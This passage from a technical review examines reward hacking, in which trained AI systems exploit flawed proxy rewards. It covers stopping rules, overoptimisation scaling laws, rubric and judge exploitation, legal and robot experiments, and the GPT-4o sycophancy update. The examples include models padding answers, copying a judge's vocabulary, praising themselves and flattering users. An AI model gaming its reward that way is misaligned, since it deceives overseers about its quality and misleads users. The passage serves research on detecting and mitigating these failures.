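The length of the proxy is the length of its list of scores after subtracting the average. In the example with padded answers, this is √2, or about 1.41. With θ at 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87 × 1.41, or about 1.22. The first stage of training gains 1.41 points of proxy reward per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. The second stage would gain only 0.71, so training stops when the poor answers run out, which is also when true reward peaks.

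The proof is geometric. Let φ be the angle between a training step and the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be up to θ away from the proxy's, and so up to φ + θ away from the step. A step lowers true reward if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so a fall is possible whenever φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. This is equivalent to the rule's condition, cos φ < sin θ. When training always takes the steepest path, the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance never increases, so later steps can't become safe again. The stopping point therefore gives the highest true reward that designers can guarantee on that path.

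This guarantee may make training stop too early. Suppose the padded answers were worth 1.5, perhaps because the extra detail was useful. The angle between the rewards would then be about 11 degrees, well within the limit of 60. Continuing would raise true reward from 1.33 to 1.5, but designers who know only the limit would have to stop. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of true reward, depending on the type of environment. The losses were very uneven, with a mean of about 10% but a median of only about 0.1% in the randomly generated environments.

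Someone also has to supply θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements where these are available, even if they are expensive to collect. The guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low, and training stops earlier than necessary if it is too high. They also describe a loop in which designers consult the true reward whenever the rule would halt training, use the result to improve the proxy and reduce θ, and then resume training. They prove that the loop reaches the best policy for the true reward after a finite number of consultations, provided that these can eventually shrink θ to zero, but the proof gives no figure for that number. Applying the rule to a language model would also mean estimating distances between distributions over an enormous number of possible texts.

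### Judging a proxy by a reference policy

Almost no realistic proxy is unhackable, so *Correlated Proxies* instead examines what makes a reward seem like a reasonable proxy. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the paper, Laidlaw (2025) described the reference policy as representing the behaviour that gave rise to the proxy. This may be the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour in the data used to learn it.

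A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, which excludes rewards that were never sensible targets, such as the negative of the true reward. A proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the reference policy.

The reward in the earlier three-answer example qualifies as a proxy, with a correlation of 0.83. It is hackable, because the policy that maximises it always gives the exploit and gets a true reward of −1, compared with 0.485 for the reference policy. This matches intuition, but the result depends on how often the reference policy gives the exploit. If we raise the exploit's share and keep the other two answers equally common, the correlation reaches zero when one answer in nine is an exploit. Above that share, the reward no longer counts as a proxy, so training on it is no longer reward hacking by this definition,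 however bad the outcome. If the reference policy never gives the exploit, the correlation is 1, although the proxy's error on the exploit is unchanged.

Whether a policy counts as hacking also depends on how good the reference policy was. At β = 3, the optimised policy in that example had a true reward of 0.41, which counts as hacking because it is below the reference policy's 0.485. Suppose the designers had instead started with a weaker model that gave 80% poor answers, 19% good ones and 1% exploits. Its true reward would be 0.18, and the correlation would still be positive, at about 0.75. A final policy with a true reward of 0.41 would then count as an improvement, even though 28% of its answers would still be exploits. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good unless we know the quality of the reference policy.

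The test is relatively easy to apply when labels are expensive, because designers can estimate the average true reward of two policies by labelling a sample of outputs from each. They don't need to search over all possible policies or know an angle. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that a policy beats the reference policy on true reward if its gain in proxy reward is large enough relative to its chi-squared divergence from the reference. This divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and gives heavy weight to large increases in rare behaviour. The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. As the policy moves further from the reference, more of its gain in proxy reward could come from the remainder.

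### A baseline with no information

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare the optimised policy with a much lower baseline, the best policy anyone could choose without information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set no higher than this baseline.

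They then ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to optimise it safely. Their lower bound multiplies a measure of how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome by the reciprocal of the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The second factor is there because the proxy needs to identify alternatives in case the agent can't achieve the first choice.

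Suppose this probability is at most one in a million, optimising an arbitrary reward would yield about 0.01, and the designers require at least 0.5. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

The result depends mainly on how far people's judgements generalise. The basic theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about the others. This assumption describes human preferences poorly. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which all outcomes within a known group have the same value, and they argue that the requirement could still be enormous. But their formula gives a much smaller bound if the groups are broad enough that a capable agent can usually reach some outcome in each.

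They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however strict the limit on how much information a proxy contains about the true reward, some proxy within that limit beats the baseline if optimisation pressure is low enough.

### Early evidence from four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how such failures arise in practice. They trained agents on nine hand-written proxies in four simulated environments: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a goal by the wrong quantity, and one measured traffic speed only near a motorway junction. For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four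 of those the fall was abrupt.

A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards did not prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of a policy, both very early in training and at the point of highest proxy reward. It was lower at the later point but usually still high. It was negative in only one case, where cars merged onto a motorway and high average speed was the proxy for short journeys. That pair of rewards showed the most hacking and very highly correlated pairs showed none, so the correlation was still informative. But it only describes how the rewards vary among runs of one policy. They can rise and fall together from run to run even when the policy is worse overall than a less capable one, so a designer who monitored only the correlation could miss the decline.

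Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network. In the merging case, small networks drove their car onto the motorway, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Stopping raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car's passengers never arrived. Other increases in capability had similar effects. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered true reward and left proxy reward about the same, and more COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on one proxy raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one.

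Greater capability was not always harmful. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks survived longer and also scored more points, which was the true reward. But the abrupt falls in true reward mean that a proxy that works with a small model may fail with a larger one, in a way that is hard to predict from the trend.

### What the definitions disagree about

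Apart from ties, every proxy that is hackable according to *Correlated Proxies* is also hackable according to Skalse and colleagues, because it ranks the optimised policy above a reference policy that is truly better. The reverse doesn't hold, so *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the *Correlated Proxies* definition as less strict. In the example with padded answers, the proxy ranks padded answers above good ones, so it is hackable under the stricter definition. True reward rises from 0.50 to 0.67 during training, then falls back to exactly where it began. If the starting policy is the reference policy, no reward hacking has occurred under *Correlated Proxies*. Whether that run was a failure depends on whether we compare the final policy with the starting point or with the result of stopping earlier.

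The definitions also differ on whether it matters which reward is the true one. For Skalse and colleagues it doesn't, since the two rewards rank the same pairs of policies in opposite orders whichever one is true. Two experiments with the diabetes simulation show how much the choice can matter. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the point of view of a patient with little money. *Correlated Proxies* used a reward that favoured spending less on insulin as the proxy and the patient's health as the true reward. An agent that spends more on insulin to keep the patient healthy would fail in the first experiment and succeed in the second.

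Researchers also disagree about which behaviour to use when measuring how well the two rewards agree. With a single question, the cosine of Karwowski and colleagues' angle equals the correlation between the rewards when every answer is equally likely. In the earlier three-answer example, that correlation is −0.5. *Correlated Proxies* weights the answers by how often the reference policy gives them and gets 0.83. The −0.5 is a sign of the exploit, but it gives equal weight to every answer, including nonsense that training might never reach. The 0.83 reflects what the designers can observe before training, when the exploit is still rare.

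A proxy can be safe in any of these senses without being useful. For example, a proxy that gives every output the same score is unhackable, but the model learns nothing from training on it.

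## How far true reward falls in practice

Plotting true reward over a training run takes many labels, because each point on the curve is an average over many outputs and each proxy being compared needs its own curve. Researchers who want to measure the fall therefore face the same shortage of labels as designers who rely on proxies. Many have a larger or better model provide the labels instead of an expert.

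### A reward model in the expert's place

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had fitted to human comparisons, and defined its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way. All these models are very small by 2026 standards.

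They optimised the proxy reward with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-N, which draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, but the answers it keeps follow a different distribution. The KL divergence of that distribution from the reference policy is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000.

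With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be constants fitted for each proxy. The gain in gold score over the reference policy was close to

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

A larger a means a larger potential gain, and a larger b means that the proxy's errors reduce it sooner. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and the whole gain is gone at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Best-of-N needs an enormous number of samples to lose the whole gain. If the gold score peaked at N = 100, the gain would disappear only at about N = 5 million.

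These formulas describe the data but were not derived from a theory. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it held at N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in true reward.

Larger proxies worked better. Under reinforcement learning, b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew while a stayed about the same, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A six-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and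 gold scores was nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning reached the same proxy score as best-of-N at a far higher KL divergence, so the same KL divergence can mean quite different amounts of optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against proxy score instead.

Since normally distributed noise would not by itself have made the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to extrapolation.

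### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. DPO inverts the exponential-tilt formula, so that the log ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one serves as the answer's reward, and fits these rewards to people's choices. The policy has no separate proxy to exploit, so one might hope that this would prevent reward hacking.

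In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two similar methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As a substitute for the true reward, they had GPT-4 choose between each model's summary and one from the dataset. As the researchers loosened the limit on KL divergence, the models' win rates rose and then fell. With the loosest limits, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

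The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-N. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

Model size mattered more here. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so the largest model's advantage may be the same benefit that Gao and colleagues found from larger proxies.

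### The limits of a gold reward model

A gold reward model is itself a learned model, so its score is an extrapolation too once the policy has moved far from the answers people compared. Gold and proxy models may also share errors, particularly when they have the same architecture and one was trained on the other's labels. An answer that exploits a shared error raises both scores, so the experiment would count it as an improvement. Gao and colleagues gave the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings.

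They considered another gap more important, the one between human labels and what people really want. An experiment with a gold model can't measure this gap because it treats the gold model's scores as correct. They gave the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### The same errors under training, selection and prompting

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) avoids these uncertainties by specifying everything. There are five possible outputs and two proxies, each with a different flaw:

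| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A greatly overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Wahi applies three methods to each. An exponential tilt with β up to 20 represents training, and best-of-N with N up to 4,096 represents selection. A weaker tilt, which can only shift probability towards one end or the other of a fixed scale of outputs, represents rewriting a prompt. These are mathematical stand-ins, and real prompts may behave quite differently. True reward starts at 0.31 in every case:

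| Method | Highest true reward, proxy A | True reward at the strongest setting, proxy A | True reward at the strongest setting, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, true reward shows the familiar rise and fall, peaking at N = 8 and dropping to 0.29 by N = 100, slightly below where it started. Under proxy B, true reward never rises, and choosing the higher-scoring of two samples already cuts it to 0.18.

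Proxy B's correlation with true reward on the reference policy's outputs is −0.43, so an ordinary check would easily expose it. Proxy A's correlation is 0.93, and a small labelled sample would probably miss its flaw. Optimizing proxy A also improves true reward at first, which may give designers false confidence.

The table does not rank the methods by safety. True reward falls little with prompting under proxy A because the restricted tilt can't put most of its probability on output 5. The restriction doesn't help under proxy B, because the output that proxy overrates is already common. True reward falls furthest with selection, partly because drawing 4,096 samples is a very strong setting.

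Wahi also describes a production system in which a revised prompt copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### A legal model that stops answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on a deliberately crude proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not the answer was right. They measured true reward on 16 sets of yes-or-no legal questions, giving 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

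Over training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The average true reward understates how much performance fell. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a missing answer 0, so the average changed little when right and wrong answers both became rare. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7% were right and 4% wrong, for an average of 0.03.

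The model had learned to write until it reached the 256-token limit on responses. The proxy rewarded length even beyond that limit, and the instructions put the answer last. Few responses gave an answer, and Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing itself or the limit had cut its answers off. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle this. The answers it did give were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but there were only about 35 of them.

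This was a single training run, and few designers would knowingly use a reward that ignores correctness, so it is better evidence of how such a failure can look on a chart than of the usual size of failures.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

The robot experiments in *CRITICHACK*, by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), used a more realistic proxy called Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's attempt at a task from camera images and the instruction. The researchers told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, trained its policy on Robometer's scores, and used the simulator's record of which drawer moved as the true measure.

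Given one successful and one failed attempt drawn at random, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but most of the failures had achieved very little. When the failure consisted of opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

| Policy | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
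| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training on Robometer raised the policy's success rate by ten points, which is a gain in true reward if only successes count. But if opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, true reward fell slightly, from a net score of 3.1 to 2.4. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether true reward rose or fell.

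The exponential tilt explains the result. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average proxy reward is above the average for the outcomes it can replace. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both became more common, replacing attempts that made no progress.

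Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions for a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube and ignore a decoy. They predicted that training would increase errors in one arrangement of the cubes but not in two others. The proxy and training method were the same in all three. In the first arrangement, the robot stacked the decoy 69% of the time after training, up from 20%. In the other two, it stopped stacking the decoy, and its success rate rose substantially, to 88% and 84%.

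The drawer effect also appeared on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record, with 120 trials in each condition. Success rates rose after both kinds of training.

The researchers could repair the reward in simulation without any labels. After each attempt, they put every object the instruction had not named back in its starting place, re-rendered the images and gave them to Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earned nothing extra. Policies trained this way opened the correct drawer about as often as those trained on the simulator's record, and had about as few wrong-drawer failures.

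### Rubrics scored by AI judges

For open-ended questions, designers increasingly use rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to score its answers. They measured true reward with a panel of three leading AI models applying the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

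With the weak judge, the proxy reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the judge had just started to credit were rejected by the whole panel. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

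The policy had found several ways to earn undeserved credit. Some answers met only part of a multi-part criterion. Others left a required claim unstated and the judge inferred it, or covered the right topic without making the specific point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the medical model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end, reaching 0.316.

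However, a better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. Three AI judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 86% of questions, but when asked to judge overall quality without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model had learned to write long answers that covered a lot but contained more false claims.

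Whether that run succeeded depends on which measure represents the true reward. The HealthBench gain does not settle this, because about three quarters of the benchmark's rubric weight also rewards including things. The overall preferences came from AI models as well. The researchers had checked these models against human graders on individual criteria, but it is unclear whether doctors would also prefer the original model overall.

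Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a known error to the proxy reward. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on an AI judge's score plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. They used the judge's score without the bonus as the reference for quality. Across two datasets and four features, the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

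Without any bonus, training on health questions raised the model's HealthBench score, here on a scale of 0 to 100, from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 with a bonus for blessing phrases. Those two scores are three or four points lower than without a bonus but still above the starting score, so these runs don't count as reward hacking in the stricter sense. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

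The policy also began exploiting some flaws in the proxy much sooner than others. On health questions, blessing phrases were initially about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and the policy was exploiting the bonus for them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so learning to answer well discouraged it, and the policy began exploiting it only at step 460. A short trial run could easily have ended before the self-praise flaw showed up.

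Even in mathematics, where answers are easier to check, a proxy that scores better on a fixed test is not necessarily safer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small model trained to check answers did well on such a test. The study then used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o's rewards standing in for the true ones. After about 450 rounds, the two sets of rewards diverged, and training eventually collapsed. Rewards from a rule-based checker, and from the same kind of small model not trained to check answers, stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout.

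### How often AI judges agree with experts

Agreement between AI judges and experts varies widely between tasks. It was high for the summaries of patient records that Croxford and colleagues studied, but judging research plans is much harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the sampling error is about ten points either way, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

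Three months later, Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The newer models were far more capable in most other respects, so designers can't assume that a stronger model is a better judge of everything.

Low agreement is more dangerous when the mistakes consistently favour bad outputs than when they are random, because random mistakes mainly slow learning down. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested an older open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on research proposals that experts had labelled as sound or unsound. With a standard prompt, the model recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt raised the second figure to 55.6% but lowered the first to 74.4%. Training against this judge with the standard prompt would rarely penalise a policy for unsound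 proposals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product involved signals from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

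OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are easy to collect and often informative, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish experiments that separated the effects of the changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

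Easily collected signals also influenced the decision to launch. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the model and seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the training reward and was not an independent check.

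The evidence against OpenAI's update came from a few expert testers, some of whom said after talking to the model that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers from many more people and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

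OpenAI published no measurements of answer quality before and after the update, so we don't know how far quality fell. The experts' comments were much vaguer than a physician's grade for a clinical note, but they were the only part of the review that correctly suggested a problem. OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give them. It has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when user trials look good.

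## How many true-reward labels an improvement needs

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, more comparisons made for better proxies, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking the number of comparisons to the gain in true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose designers have M comparisons and let the policy move a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy. The largest gain they can achieve then grows roughly as

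√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of the two quantities limits the improvement, so having many labels is of little use unless the policy is also allowed to move far, and vice versa. Because of the logarithm and the square root, extra labels bring steeply diminishing returns.

### The model

Aouad and colleagues imagine a large collection of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This resembles Marklund and colleagues' assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, which crudely represents how well labels carry over between prompts. If p is 1, every labelled response could answer every prompt.

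The designers pick M pairs of responses without knowing anything about their rewards or which prompt will come up, and a labeller says which response in each pair is better. The reference policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so its average true reward is μ. The optimised policy sees the labels and the prompt before choosing a response, and its gain is its average true reward minus μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that, however cleverly the policy uses the labels,

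gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

### Two limits on the gain

The limit from K follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. That solution shows that no policy's average reward, minus its KL divergence divided by β, can exceed (1/β) × ln Z, where Z is the average of e^(β × reward) under the reference policy. This holds for any reward, including the true one. When rewards are normally distributed, (1/β) × ln Z equals μ + βσ²/2. Therefore, for every positive β,

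gain ≤ K/β + βσ²/2

The right-hand side reaches its minimum, σ√(2K), at β = √(2K)/σ. Even a policy trained directly on the true reward can't gain more than this. The bound's square-root shape matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The rewards are independent, so the labels give no information about any other response, whose expected true reward remains μ. All of the gain must therefore come from compared responses that suit the prompt. There are at most 2pM of these on average, and the policy can do no better than to choose the best one.

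It remains to bound how good the best one can be. Let L be its lead over μ, or zero if no such response is above μ. Then e^(βL) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(β × (reward − μ)) over all these responses, because the sum includes the best one. Each term averages e^(β²σ²/2), so the average of e^(βL) is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(β²σ²/2). The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, which gives

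average of L ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/β + βσ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best choice of β gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The second argument doesn't depend on the content of the labels, so it would still hold if each comparison revealed the exact true rewards of both responses. In this model, only labelling more responses can raise the ceiling, and using more informative labels can't.

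### A labelling scheme that comes close

Aouad and colleagues show that a gain of this order is possible by choosing about √(2M) responses and having the labeller compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, the labeller can rank 774 responses. For each new prompt, the policy finds the ranked responses that suit the prompt, draws up to e^K of them at random and picks the highest-ranked. Picking one response out of s in this way produces a KL divergence of at most ln s, so the policy stays within the limit K.

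The scheme also works if the labeller makes random mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The designers then rank the responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. Each response takes part in many comparisons, so the mistakes tend to average out.

When M and K are both large, the gain approaches σ√(2 × min(K, ln(p√(2M)))). Since ln √(2M) is half of ln(2M), this falls short of the ceiling by a factor of up to about √2. The gap is wider with small budgets. The figures below assume that p is 1, that labels are exact and that K is unlimited:

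| Comparisons | Ceiling on the gain | Responses ranked | Average gain from the top-ranked response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3.0σ | 9 | 1.5σ |
| 600 | 3.8σ | 34 | 2.1σ |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 774 | 3.2σ |

If labels are the constraint and the gain is strictly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 labels multiplies the gain by √(12.6/6.4), or about 1.4. At ten minutes a label, 600 labels take 100 hours of a physician's time, and 300,000 take 50,000 hours. To double the gain from 600 labels, log M would have to quadruple, which would take 600⁴ labels, or about 130 billion.

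Returns diminish less sharply at first if labels carry over poorly between prompts. If only one response in 1,000 suits a given prompt, the same 500-fold increase raises the ceiling by a factor of 2.8, though the ceiling starts much lower.

### Setting the KL budget

Raising the KL limit K above ln(1 + 2pM) can't raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller K wastes some of the information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of labels justifies raising K by at most ln 2, about 0.69.

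This rule describes how K should grow, but not its starting value. With 300,000 comparisons and p equal to 1, increasing K stops helping the labelling scheme at about 6.7, while the ceiling keeps rising until K is about 13.3. For best-of-N, those values correspond to about 2,100 and 1.6 million samples. In practice nobody knows p, so designers would still have to find a suitable K by measurement.

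### Why true reward might level off

In the proof, the proxy reward of each response is its expected true reward given the labels (the posterior mean). If a response's true reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the labels, its proxy reward is 0.5. A policy that chooses many such responses will also get an average true reward of about 0.5. More generally, average proxy reward equals average true reward for every policy that relies only on the labels and the prompt.

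If the designers loosen the KL limit, every policy they allowed before is still available, so the highest average proxy reward can't go down. True reward equals proxy reward on average, so it can't go down either. But the labels limit how high true reward can go, so it eventually levels off.

When the proxy equals the posterior mean of the true reward, more optimisation pressure may not help, but it does no harm on average. In the earlier three-answer example, if nobody had labelled an exploit, the posterior mean for exploits would depend on what the designers had reason to believe about unfamiliar answers. If such answers are usually bad, it would be low, and training on it would make exploits rarer. The proxy in that example instead scored exploits above good answers. The guarantee holds only on average over the true rewards that fit the labels, so an unlucky policy can still do worse than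 the reference policy.

A proxy can also be miscalibrated without making the true reward fall. In an example from Wahi, the proxy is the true reward plus a constant, so both rank outputs in the same order and best-of-N selects the same ones.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out which errors matter for best-of-N. If the possible outputs for a prompt are ranked by proxy reward, the average true reward at each rank forms a curve. The true reward from best-of-N is a weighted average of this curve, and raising N shifts the weight towards the top ranks. At N = 64, about half the weight is on the top 1% of outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that true reward can fall as N grows only if the curve turns down somewhere. A downturn confined to the top 0.1% has little effect until N approaches 1,000, so a test with a few dozen samples would probably miss it.

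They then examine which kinds of error cause a downturn, assuming that true rewards are bounded and that the proxy's errors don't depend on them. With normally distributed errors, best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, the average true reward levels off above the reference policy's. With even heavier tails, an extremely high proxy score mostly reflects an extreme error, and the whole gain disappears as N grows. If errors are instead larger on bad outputs than on good ones, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than choosing at random.

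Gui and colleagues also looked for downturns in existing data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by proxy reward were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With one reward model, the code's correctness rose to a peak at N = 2, then fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, selecting between just two programs already lowered correctness. The other four tasks showed no such problem, but pools of 32 responses can't rule out a decline at larger N.

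*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that reversed the ranking of either the best or the worst responses. When the errors were among the best responses, results looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew.

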